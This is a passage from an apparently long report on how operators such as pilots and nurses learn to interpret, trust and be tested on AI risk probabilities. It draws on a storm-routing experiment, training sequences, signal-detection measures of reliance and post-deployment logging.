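Higher is better in every row, and only the last row favours hiding the panel. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the first two measures so that a higher number would mean more workload, and confusion about the direction may explain the mismatch. Unless the averages are wrong, the study is not good evidence that busy operators should see less.

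### Displays that adapt to measured workload

A more ambitious idea is to measure the operator's workload and adapt the display to it. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would use brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate the operator's workload, stress and emotion, and then estimate trust from these. An overloaded operator would get a short summary of the explanation, while one with attention to spare could get more detail. The framework has not yet been tested in an experiment.

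The difficulty of measuring workload accurately is a serious obstacle. Vogl and colleagues explain that bodily signals are noisy and vary between people and situations, and that models built on them often fail to carry over to new operators. They avoided the problem by scripting every task in advance, so their software always had information about upcoming tasks, but this isn't possible in a real cockpit.

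Even a fairly good sensor would make many mistakes, because overload is rare. Suppose that a pilot is overloaded for 10 minutes in every 100, and that the sensor detects 80% of overloaded minutes but also wrongly detects overload in 10% of the others. It would simplify the display for 8 overloaded minutes and 9 normal ones, so more than half of the simplified minutes would be unnecessary. It would also leave the display complicated for the other 2 overloaded minutes.

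In their framework's rules for when the AI is performing badly, Fernando and colleagues suggest explanations that correct the problem or offer a fallback, but also ones that reassure the person and help to recover trust. They want to build trust quickly in emergency teams that have had no time to develop it. But reassuring operators about a risk figure while the AI is performing badly would encourage misuse just when they are busy and least likely to check.

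Adapting the display to the model's weaknesses looks more promising than adapting it to the operator's state. The weather or the patient's record can show when the model is likely to be wrong, so this approach needs no sensors on the operator. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest researching a related idea, a live indicator of each decision's difficulty, which might help people judge when they need a fuller explanation.

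If an organisation still wants the display to respond to workload, it could use conditions it can observe directly, such as the phase of flight, the number of aircraft in a controller's sector or the number of patients per nurse. These are cruder than a brain signal, but operators can predict them and learn what the display will do. Only the reasons and other details should change, while the figure and its warning sign should stay in the same place.

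## Training operators with practice and feedback

Operators have to learn what a risk figure means, and how far to rely on it, before the busy period. Parmar and Thomas think simulator practice could be central to that. Their experiment, the closest test of the idea so far, shows that students made better decisions with a risk figure, but it is much weaker evidence that the practice caused the improvement.

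### How the storm experiment worked

Parmar and Thomas tested 343 undergraduates at Georgia Tech and analysed the 324 who had answered more than 85% of the test questions. They randomly assigned the students to four groups, which all saw the same radar maps and routes. One group of 73 had only the radar. The other three groups also had a risk figure. Its accuracy was typical of current forecasting for one group (81 students), perhaps achievable soon for another (88), and far beyond current technology for the third (82).

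In half of the trials, students judged whether a route would stay at least 20 nautical miles from hazardous weather for the next 45 minutes. In the other half, they chose between a safe route and an unsafe one.

The 20 training trials used 20 different storms, and each trial had four steps:

1. Three past radar images, 15 minutes apart, played once.
2. The student looked at the latest map, with the risk figure if the group had one, and made a decision.
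3. The student rated how confident they were in the decision.
4. Three later radar images showed whether the route had met hazardous weather.

The test used ten more storms, with four decisions in each, to imitate a three-hour flight. Students saw the past images only before the first decision and the outcomes only after the fourth. Parmar and Thomas did not tell them how accurate the figure was, because they wanted to see what people would learn from experience alone.

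### What the students gained from the figure

The students' Brier scores come from their confidence ratings. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the students with only the radar did barely better than guessing.

| Group | Figure alone | Students, training | Students, test | Students, overall | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No figure** | – | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | – |
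| **Current accuracy** | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 33% |
| **Moderate accuracy** | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 40% |
| **High accuracy** | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 50% |

The last column compares how much each group improved on 0.24 with how much it would have improved by matching the figure. With the moderately accurate figure, for example, students gained 0.06 but would have gained 0.15 by matching it.

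Students could easily have matched the figure on single routes. A student who saw 37% could have answered "safe" and reported 63% confidence. With two routes, students could have done better than the figure, because they had a number for each route and one route was always safe. They did score better on those trials, but overall they used at most half of the figure's value.

People who use an automated aid often do worse than the aid would have done alone. Short reviews several experiments that found this, especially when the aid was very reliable, although people with the aid still did better than people without one. The storm students fit this pattern, falling short of the figure by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.10 as it became more accurate.

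After practice, students given a figure with current forecasting accuracy scored 0.22 on the test, against 0.24 for students with no figure. Parmar and Thomas accept that performance at this level was low, and they call for research with pilots before anyone installs such a tool. Training can help operators use a model's predictions, but it can't add much if those predictions are inaccurate.

The paper also misprints the formula for the skill score as (1 − BS)/BS(reference). For the high-accuracy group, that would give 0.86/0.24, or about 3.6, but a skill score can't exceed 1. The standard formula, 1 − BS/BS(reference), gives 0.08, 0.25 and 0.42 for the three groups. Parmar and Thomas report 0.08, 0.26 and 0.41, so they evidently used the standard formula, and the misprint doesn't affect their results.

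### Whether practice caused the improvement

Students made more correct decisions as training went on and as they worked through the test storms. In the test, the high-accuracy group improved more than the others. During training, however, the groups with a figure did not improve significantly faster than the group without one, so part of the improvement probably came from learning the task rather than learning to use the figure.

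Parmar and Thomas argue that learning transferred from training to the test, because students who did well in one did well in the other. The correlation between training and test performance was 0.16 with no figure, and rose from 0.29 to 0.61 to 0.77 as the figure became more accurate. But these correlations could arise without any learning. If some students followed the figure from the start and others ignored it throughout, the followers would do better in both phases, and their advantage would grow with the figure's accuracy. Parmar reports that in the high-accuracy group, performance on the first ten training trials alone had a correlation of 0.61 with test performance, which means that much of the difference between students was present early on. The experiment did not include a group that had the figure but no practice, which would have helped to settle the matter.

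Accuracy fell from the first decision in each storm to the fourth, and this fall is also hard to interpret. Parmar and Thomas attribute it to the ageing radar loop and the lack of feedback. The fall was smaller in the high-accuracy group. The figure itself should not have become less accurate as a storm went on, so students who relied on it completely should have held steady, and the decline suggests that many were still relying on the radar. But the four decisions always came in the same order, and the pattern differed greatly between storms, so the later routes may have been harder. Replaying the radar loop before every decision might help, as Parmar and Thomas suggest, though they also cite several studies in which looping radar did not help pilots fly safely around storms.

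The experiment did not vary the explanation, workload or time pressure, and it provides little evidence about pilots. Parmar tried to recruit some online. About 315 opened the link, but 70% stopped at the consent page and only 21 took part, two of them in the group without a figure. Their results were roughly similar to the students', which is mildly reassuring, but with groups of two to seven people the similarity could easily be due to chance.

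### Whether the practice figures were calibrated

Figures generated from known outcomes, as Parmar and Thomas's were, can still be well calibrated. *AI UQ to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) describes experiments that also used known answers, to give people well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. A researcher could assign a 20% storm risk to ten routes and make sure that two of them met a storm.

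The averages that Parmar and Thomas report don't match those expected from a calibrated probability. Half of their routes were unsafe, so a calibrated probability would average 1 − 2 × BS on the unsafe routes and 2 × BS on the safe ones, where BS is the Brier score.

| Figure | Brier score | Reported average, unsafe and safe routes | Average if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderate accuracy** | 0.09 | 70% and 30% | 82% and 18% |
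| **High accuracy** | 0.04 | 80% and 20% | 92% and 8% |

The reported averages, 70% on unsafe routes and 30% on safe ones, can't be exactly right. They give a Brier score of 0.09 only if every route shows exactly 70% or 30%, and the sample screens in the paper show 29%, 37% and 89%. Parmar and Thomas may have calculated the averages by taking the square root of the Brier score, which ignores the spread of the figures. Taken literally, the averages would mean that the figures were too cautious, too low for unsafe routes and too high for safe ones. Parmar and Thomas posted the individual figures online, so a researcher who wants to build on the experiment can group them and count the outcomes.

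Calibration matters because people learn from feedback what the numbers mean. If nearly every practice route marked 70% met a storm, a good student would learn that 70% means "almost certainly" and then misread a well-calibrated 70% in a real cockpit. Trainers should therefore take practice cases from the model that operators will use, or at least match its calibration.

### Learning from feedback and being told

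The simplest alternative to practice is to tell operators how accurate the risk figure is. People believe such statements, sometimes even after using the aid for days should have corrected them. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, gave people two tasks at once and an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that the aid was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. Participants told 90% corrected their view after the first day, but those told 60% still underrated the aid when the experiments ended, after two days in one and four in the other.

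The groups used the aid in much the same way, so the false statements did little practical harm in that study. There is still a reason not to understate a model's accuracy out of caution, because experience may not correct the error.

Experience can also leave people with inaccurate estimates of an automated system's reliability. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students found out whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The most recent outcome also had a large effect on their estimates.

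One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compare, the delta rule, has this kind of learner in mind:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how strongly the latest case counts. Suppose a pilot thinks the storm figure is right 80% of the time, has an α of 0.2, and mistakenly counts the figure as wrong whenever it is 37% and the flight is clear. One clear flight lowers the pilot's estimate to 64%, and three in a row lower it to 41%. Even if the figure is perfectly accurate, three consecutive flights at 37% will all be clear a quarter of the time.

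In another experiment, feedback did not make trust follow reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 online participants judge whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the right answer after each of 300 trials. Those who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust changed significantly as the aid's reliability changed.

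The two results may differ because the experimenters asked different questions. Strickland and colleagues asked students to estimate a probability after every case, which makes people keep count. Holland and Neyedli asked whether people agreed with a general statement about trusting the system, which they can answer without counting. If so, trainers should ask operators to estimate how often routes marked 30% meet a storm, and then show them the actual count.

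Some evidence supports practice with forecasts. Parmar and Thomas report that in Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Decision Making Among Nonexperts* (2009), repeated practice followed by feedback helped people learn to use the uncertainty in weather forecasts. The online participants in Li and Steyvers's puzzle experiment learned over 50 rounds to correct for inflated confidence percentages.

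Operators probably need both to be told how accurate the model is and to practise using it. Knowing the accuracy gives them a good starting estimate, and practice shows them what it feels like to act on it. They also need to be told about any change to the model, because they would be slow to notice it. But no experiment cited here has compared telling operators how accurate a risk figure is, letting them practise with it, and doing both.

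### Why rare events defeat learning on the job

Operators might seem able to learn a figure's accuracy from daily work. For rare events they can't. If the true risk is 1% each time, the chance that 100 exposures pass without a single event is 0.99^100, which is 37%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the storm example.)

| True risk per exposure | Chance of no event in 100 exposures | Exposures needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
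|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 90% | About 3,000 |
| **1%** | 37% | About 300 |
| **5%** | 0.6% | About 60 |

If 1,000 operators each have 100 exposures to a risk that the model correctly puts at 1%, about 366 of them will see no event, 370 will see one, and 264 will see two or more. Many in the first group will think that the model exaggerates the risk, and many in the last group will think that it understates it, though they all had the same accurate model. Together they will have seen about 1,000 events in 100,000 exposures, which is plenty for an analyst to check the figure from the organisation's records, though no operator could do so from memory.

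Operators can also misjudge how often the model fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and overtrust the system. People tend to undertrust aids that fail often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that they often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, possibly because they expected it to be perfect and give too much weight to each mistake. In the same squadron or airline, pilots who have never seen a storm model fail may trust it too much, while a pilot who met a storm last month when the model gave a 5% risk may trust it too little.

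### Letting trainees meet the failures

Simulators can show trainees failures that they would otherwise wait years to see, and some evidence suggests that this exposure would keep them alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an aid's failures when the aid was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the job by hand, so exposure to failures reduces complacency but does not eliminate it.

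Showing too many failures in practice could also do harm. If the model is wrong in half of the practice cases, trainees may conclude that it is wrong half the time in real use, and Barg-Walkow and Rogers's results suggest that this low opinion could last. Trainers should say how often each kind of failure happens in real use and keep the failure cases separate from the ordinary ones.

They also have to choose failures that would change a decision. Short gives the example of schools that close at 6 inches of snow. A forecast of 3 inches when 5 fall is harmless, but a forecast of 4 inches when 6 fall leads to the wrong decision, although both are wrong by 2 inches.

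Short also separates mistakes caused by an unpredictable world from mistakes in the algorithm, a distinction that is especially useful for risk figures. A clear flight after an 80% risk figure is usually just one of the one in five expected at that figure, so the pilot has nothing to detect. A low figure when new storms are forming is a model error, and pilots can learn to recognize the signs of it. Trainees who can't tell the two apart may spend their effort looking for causes of chance outcomes.

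### How test pilots came to trust a ground-collision system

Pilots came to trust the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System through demonstration. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Its main purpose is to save pilots who have lost consciousness or lost track of which way is up. Pilots can switch it off, so it can protect them only if they trust it enough to leave it on.

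The developers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the collision. To find out what pilots would tolerate, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers then set the system to act late enough that pilots would not find it a nuisance, but early enough for the aircraft to clear the ground.

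Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in flight tests, and it used the same manoeuvre that pilots learn. Two arrows on the head-up display, which converge as a pull-up nears, let them anticipate what the system would do.

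Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could also encourage overtrust. A pilot who can see exactly how close the system is to acting might fly lower and more aggressively, using the system as a combat aid when it is meant only as a last resort.

This is a small set of interviews with expert pilots, and it did not compare them with pilots who had seen no demonstration. Some of the researchers also worked for organisations that tested the system. Still, the case fits the laboratory evidence on false alarms and reliability, and the pilots had relied on the system with their lives at stake.

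This system is easier to demonstrate than a risk figure. A pilot who sees the ground coming up and feels the aircraft pull away knows that the system worked. The outcome of one flight at 37% can't show whether the figure was right, so trainers have to use a batch of cases. The developers' method of finding the pilots' limits is easier to apply to risk figures. An airline could have its pilots fly simulated routes towards storms without showing them the figure, note when each one turns away, and compare the model's probability at that moment with the proposed action threshold. If most pilots turn at 10% and the threshold is 20%, they will probably think the figure comes too late, and the airline should find out why before going further.

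### A training sequence

No experiment has tested a full course that trains operators to use risk probabilities, so the steps below are ordered by what an operator must know before starting each one.

| Step | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Meaning** | States what the figure covers and leaves out | No direct test. An advance explanation helped people use an aid in a simplified ship-navigation task. |
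| **2. Worked cases** | Goes through past cases with an instructor | No direct test |
| **3. Simulated cases** | Decides, then sees the outcome | Parmar and Thomas's students improved, but no group went without practice |
| **4. Model failures** | Learns which conditions make the figure wrong | Indirect, from other kinds of automation |
| **5. "What if" trials** | Changes the route and sees how the figure changes | No direct test |
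| **6. Load** | Repeats the earlier steps with less time and more tasks | No direct test |

For the first step, an instructor can show operators a probability and ask what would count as the event, what period the probability covers and what the model leaves out. Operators should answer in their own words, because agreeing with a definition doesn't show that they understand it. A pilot who says that 37% means "a storm will cover 37% of the route" needs to go over the definition again before seeing any cases.

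Worked cases then show how figures and outcomes fit together. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the experimenters introduced an automated mine detector by showing people an example of a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. A risk figure needs a similar set, but with different lessons:

| | Met a storm | Stayed clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Figure of 80%** | Expected in 8 of 10 cases | Expected in 2 of 10, so not a false alarm |
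| **Figure of 5%** | Expected in 1 of 20 cases, so not proof of a fault | Expected in 19 of 20 |

The third step needs enough cases for a pattern to appear. With ten random cases at a true 70%, chance alone will produce five storms or fewer about 15% of the time, and the trainee will learn the wrong thing. The trainer can avoid this by fixing the number of storms in each group:

| Figure shown | Cases | Storms |
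|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 |

The instructor should present the cases in random order and give the totals only at the end. A trainee who diverts at 20% or more, as the airline's rule requires, will divert 30 times, 15 of them unnecessarily, and will continue 10 times and meet one storm. Before pilots start using the figure, they should see that correct use produces these results. The instructor should therefore grade the decision rather than the outcome, and praise a pilot who continued at 10% even if that flight met the storm. The instructor should also explain that storms are far more common in this set than in ordinary flying.

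Showing trainees their own Brier score next to the risk figure's may help. If a student in the storm experiment had learned that they scored 0.18 and the figure alone would have scored 0.09, they would have had a clear reason to rely on it more. Nobody seems to have tried this with a risk figure.

Failure cases come fourth, once trainees know what ordinary bad luck looks like. Using the invented storm model from the accuracy check, the trainer could show two sets of 20 routes, all with a stated risk of 20%. Ten routes meet hazardous weather in the set from evenings when new storms are forming, while only three or four do in the set among established storms. Trainees should learn to tell these conditions apart from the map or the warning sign. They should also hear that new storms accounted for only 100 of the 1,000 routes at that risk level, so that they don't distrust the other 900.

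Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, recommend scenarios in which an AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer, so that pilots practise saying aloud what they are unsure of and how they would check it. Instructors would assess how well a crew notices and handles its own confusion, and the debriefing would cover successes as well as mistakes. They also note that regulators have no common standard for these skills. The paper proposes this training but does not test it in an experiment. Its scenarios suit risk figures well, because a pilot who sees a 22% risk against a 20% threshold, with a better forecast due in five minutes, also has no clear right answer.

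In "what if" trials, the operator changes the plan and sees how the estimated risk changes. A pilot might find that turning cuts the risk sharply, while slowing down barely changes it. Parmar and Thomas propose this practice because it would show operators how risk depends on their own actions and let them compare the tool's answers with their own judgement. The simulator should then play out both routes, since a pilot can fly only one in a real flight.

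Trainers should use this practice to show pilots that the lowest of several risk figures tends to be too low. Suppose four alternative routes each have a true risk of 20%, and the model's figure for each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one route will show 10%. A pilot who picks the lowest figure will therefore nearly always believe that the risk has halved when it hasn't changed. Neighbouring routes often share errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the lowest of many figures is still more likely to be too low than a figure for a single route. Pilots may also learn to steer until the display shows 19%, much as Lyons and colleagues feared that pilots would fly by the arrows. Trainees should practise looking for a route with a clear reason to be safer, such as one that passes behind the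 storm line.

The last step repeats the same kinds of cases under time pressure and a heavier workload. Parmar and Thomas suggest that simulator training focus on emergencies, because operators rarely meet them and will be very busy when they do. The trainer can first shorten the time for each decision, then restore it and add radio calls and a fuel problem, and finally combine the two. If a trainee's decisions get worse, the trainer can then tell whether the cause is the lack of time or the other tasks. The trainer should include some misleading figures at every stage and watch for trainees who accept them when busy and those who stop looking at the figures.

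## Testing whether operators' trust is appropriate

A pilot can finish the training and say they trust the storm figure, yet still follow it when it is misleading or ignore it when it is sound. An airline therefore has to test what pilots do with the figure, before and after it goes into service.

### Why asking operators is not enough

At the end of the storm experiment, Parmar and Thomas gave the students a widely used questionnaire with seven statements expressing trust in a system and five expressing distrust. The table shows the average scores, with the distrust answers reversed so that a higher number means more trust.

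| Group | Brier score of the figure | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| **No figure** | – | 4.16 |
| **Current accuracy** | 0.18 | 4.02 |
| **Moderate accuracy** | 0.09 | 4.57 |
| **High accuracy** | 0.04 | 4.58 |

Students' trust only partly matched the figure's accuracy. Students with the least accurate figure trusted it significantly less than students with the two more accurate ones did. But students with the most accurate figure trusted it no more than those with the moderate one, although its Brier score (lower is better) was less than half as high. In the high-accuracy group alone, students who trusted the figure more also had better Brier scores of their own.

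Only 46% to 69% of students answered the distrust questions, compared with 81% to 91% for the trust questions. Parmar and Thomas suspect that the questionnaire suits alarms and more automated systems better than probabilities. For example, one statement describes the system as deceptive, and it is unclear what that would mean for a probability of 37%.

They also interpret a high score as overtrust, but whether 6 out of 7 is too high depends on how good the figure is.

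Ranes and colleagues compared answers to the same questionnaire with behaviour. The 17 US Army aviators in their study averaged about 2,200 flight hours and handled four tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. They used the automation about equally at both levels, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it.

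The type of task mattered much more. Aviators chose to automate the fuel task in 59 of 68 cases, the tracking task in 51, the radio task in 25, and the warning lights in 24. They were also more likely to accept the software's offer to take over a task when their workload was higher.

Reliance that changes with workload but not with reliability is a warning sign, and the trust ratings did not reveal it. The study can't show that aviators in general behave this way, because the sample was small and five minutes may be too short for people to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability.

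Questions are still useful for finding out why operators behave as they do. Asking "When would you ignore this figure?" could reveal a misreading that training missed.

### Measuring reliance in behaviour

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on an AI's advice appropriately, meaning that they could tell correct advice from incorrect and acted accordingly. Ten of the studies judged reliance from the final decision alone, a method that would credit a pilot with relying on the model's risk figure even if the pilot would have diverted without it.

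Another ten compared people's first decision, made before they saw the advice, with their final one. This gives two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which they switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept to their own decision.

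Suppose a pilot's initial decision is wrong in 40 cases where the risk figure supports the correct decision, and the pilot switches in 30 of them. Relative AI reliance is then 75%. If the pilot's initial decision is right in 20 cases where the figure supports the wrong one, and the pilot keeps the original decision in 12, relative self-reliance is 60%.

Tests that ask operators for a first decision before showing them the risk probability may underestimate how much pilots will rely on it in service. A cockpit display shows the probability from the start, and people under time pressure are less willing to change a decision they have already made. Testers could ask for a first decision in a separate set of cases and show the probability from the start in the rest.

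Weight of advice, the measure that Rosbach and colleagues used in their pathology study, shows how far a figure moves an operator's own estimate, but not whether it should. To judge that, the tester has to compare the weight operators give to sound figures with the weight they give to misleading ones. An operator who gives both the same weight can't tell them apart. The measure doesn't work when the operator's first estimate equals the figure, because the formula then divides by zero. The review prints the formula with the numerator and denominator swapped, so testers should not copy it from there.

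### A loss that total accuracy hides

Suppose operators see 100 figures, 80 sound and 20 misleading. They accept a figure by doing what it implies and reject it by doing the opposite.

| | Quiet | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound figures accepted** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| **Misleading figures rejected** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Correct decisions** | 86 | 84 |
| **Sensitivity, *d*′** | 1.81 | 1.39 |
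| **Bias, *c*** | −0.38 | −0.95 |

The operators make only two fewer correct decisions in total, which a manager might reasonably ignore, but they now accept 12 misleading figures instead of 6. Someone who accepted every figure without checking it would still get 80 decisions right.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of sound figures that operators accept and *F* is the share of misleading figures that they accept, then:

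*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. In the quiet condition, *d*′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 when calculated from unrounded values. A *d*′ of 0 means operators can't distinguish sound figures from misleading ones, and a higher value means they distinguish them better. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting figures. Under load, these operators distinguish less well and also accept more readily. If operators accept all or none of the figures of one kind, *z* is infinite, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total.

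A bias towards accepting can be appropriate, because most of the figures are sound. If both kinds of error were equally bad, operators in the quiet condition would make the most correct decisions with a *c* of about −0.77, which means accepting more readily than they do now. If accepting a misleading figure were ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best *c* would be about +0.51. With that weighting, the operators' actual errors would add up to 68 units of harm in the quiet condition (8 sound figures rejected and 6 misleading ones accepted) and 124 under load. A tester therefore has to estimate how harmful each kind of error is before deciding whether a bias is too large.

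### Adapting the measures to a probability

A single risk figure isn't simply right or wrong, so the tester can use the action threshold to classify each figure as sound or misleading. A figure is misleading if its error puts it on the wrong side of the threshold, which would change the decision. The tester can estimate the true risk from how often storms occurred on similar past routes.

The table uses the earlier threshold of 20%, with $600 for a diversion and an average loss of $3,000 from meeting a storm.

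| Figure shown | True risk | Best action | The figure is | Average cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 35% | Divert | Sound | $450 |
| 12% | 10% | Continue | Sound | $300 |
| 12% | 40% | Divert | Misleading | $600 |
| 37% | 5% | Continue | Misleading | $450 |

The last column lets the tester score a choice without waiting for the outcome. A pilot who continues at a true risk of 40% accepts an average loss of $1,200 to avoid a $600 diversion, which is a bad choice even if the flight stays clear.

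Pilots may also use the figure with a threshold of their own. To find it, the tester can count how often each pilot diverts at different figures. These results are invented:

| Figure shown | Pilot A diverts | Pilot B diverts | Pilot C diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 15% | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 25% | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 60% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

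Pilot A follows the airline's threshold. Pilot B's choices hardly depend on the figure, which is disuse if the figure is sound. Pilot C relies on the figure but waits for a much higher risk, so the airline should discuss the threshold with this pilot. More training on what the figure means probably wouldn't help Pilot C.

Testers can also check trust by asking pilots to estimate the chance of meeting a storm, then grouping the answers and comparing them with outcomes, as an analyst does for the model. Brier scores then show whether pilots estimate risk more accurately with the model's figure than without it, and whether their estimates with it are more accurate than the figure alone.

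Parmar and Thomas used signal detection in another way that also suits probabilities. Their *d*′ measured how well students distinguished safe routes from unsafe ones, and it rose with the accuracy of the figure. This shows the figure helped, but not that students could recognise a misleading one.

### Laying out a test

A good test uses the people who will do the job. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and about a third simulated the AI. Such studies are useful for developing measures, but they can't show how a particular group of controllers or nurses will behave.

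Operators should use three versions of the display: one without the risk probability, one with the probability alone, and one with the probability and an explanation. They should use each version in both quiet and busy conditions, with different but equally difficult cases and in varying order. The tester can then make five comparisons.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| **Figure and no figure** | Do operators decide better with the figure? |
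| **With and without the explanation** | Does the explanation help? |
| **Quiet and busy, same display** | How much harm does load do? |
| **Benefit of the explanation when busy and when quiet** | Do busy operators gain more from understanding the figure? |
| **Operators and the figure alone** | Do operators improve on a rule that always follows the figure? |

The last comparison needs no extra session because an analyst can apply the airline's threshold to the same cases. If operators do worse than the threshold alone, they are rejecting too many sound figures or making mistakes of their own. If they do better, they are catching some of the misleading figures.

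The busy test condition should copy a difficult hour of real work, with the usual radio calls, alarms and interruptions. The tester should also score how well operators handle these, because a pilot who makes better diversion decisions but misses two calls from the controller may be no safer.

The misleading figures planted in a test should include some that are too low and some that are too high. In some cases the operator should have a clue that the figure is wrong, such as new storms growing on the map, because an operator who rejects a figure without one is only lucky. The remaining cases show what happens when the operator can't detect the error and only a better model would help.

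It is harder to choose how often to plant misleading figures. If 1 figure in 20 is misleading in real use, a 100-case test at the same rate will contain only five. Raising the number to 20 gives more data but could make operators more suspicious than they would be at work. One compromise is to keep the real rate in the first session, add more misleading figures in the last, and analyse the two sessions separately. Testers should tell operators the true rate afterwards, as in training.

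The organisation should write down its pass mark before anyone sees the results. For example, it might require busy operators to accept 90% of sound figures and reject 60% of the detectably misleading ones.

### What a small test can't rule out

Suppose 30 pilots each see one misleading figure and all 30 reject it. That looks like a perfect result. But if pilots really accepted such figures 10% of the time, 30 trials would still pass without a failure about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The highest failure rate that remains plausible after *n* trials with no failures, at the usual 95% level, is:

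1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an event never occurs in 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 9.5%. For 100 trials, the bound is 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials, for the same reason that an operator needs about 300 exposures to be fairly sure of seeing a 1% event.

Comparing two conditions also requires many cases. If the cases are independent, a tester needs about 42 misleading figures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40% in the share that operators reject. Ten pilots who see five misleading figures each provide 50 cases, but probably less information than 50 pilots who see one each, because a pilot who accepts one misleading figure is likely to accept others.

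The central question, whether explanations help operators more when they are busy, takes the most cases to answer. The test has to compare an explanation's effect under high workload with its effect under low workload. To detect an effect of the same size, it needs about four times as many cases as a test of whether the explanation helps on average. A single airline may not have enough pilots, which is a good reason for several airlines to share a test.

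### What to log after introduction

Most of the reviewed studies measured one-off interactions, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that few tracked reliance as people or systems changed. An organisation with a live system can use its logs to track reliance over time.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Figure, time, model version and age of the data | Reconstructing what the operator saw |
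| Warnings shown and extra pages opened | Finding out whether operators check when they should |
| Action taken and how long it took | Measuring reliance and hesitation |
| Number of aircraft, patients or open tasks | Comparing busy periods with quiet ones |
| Outcome, including what later radar shows about abandoned routes | Checking the figure and sorting sound figures from misleading ones |
| A short reason when an operator overrides the threshold | Finding hazards that the model leaves out |

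Analysts need to measure operators' agreement with sound and misleading risk figures separately, because they can't tell from a rise in overall agreement alone whether reliance is getting better or worse. Operators who follow more of the sound figures but no more of the misleading ones are learning which to trust, while those who follow more of both may have stopped checking.

The organisation should also set limits for the model in advance. Suppose 100 new routes each month have a stated risk of 20%, and the limit is 30 routes meeting a storm. If the stated risk is accurate and the routes are independent, the monthly count will reach 30 in only about 1 month in 90. If the true frequency has risen to 35%, the count will reach 30 in about seven months out of eight. An accurate model would still reach the limit in about one year in eight, so the first response should be an urgent review, with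 a warning to pilots in the meantime.

Some signs call for withdrawing the figure:

- The display shows an old figure as if it were current, or a figure for the wrong route or patient.
- The review confirms that figures near the action threshold are wrong, and the developers can't correct them quickly.
- Busy operators follow misleading figures more often than the pass mark allowed, and a clearer warning doesn't help.
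- Operators make worse decisions than they did before the figure arrived, in comparable conditions.

If operators ignore a reliable risk probability, the organisation should first find out why. If it can't fix the cause, it should remove the display, because a display that changes no decisions still takes up attention.

Withdrawing the risk probability is safe only if operators can still work without it. The review warns that overreliance can erode people's skills and that studies rarely measure this. A yearly simulator session without the probability would show whether operators are losing their skills.

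### What EU law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, are directly relevant to risk figures. Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to make these systems clear enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. For the storm figure, those circumstances would include new storms forming.

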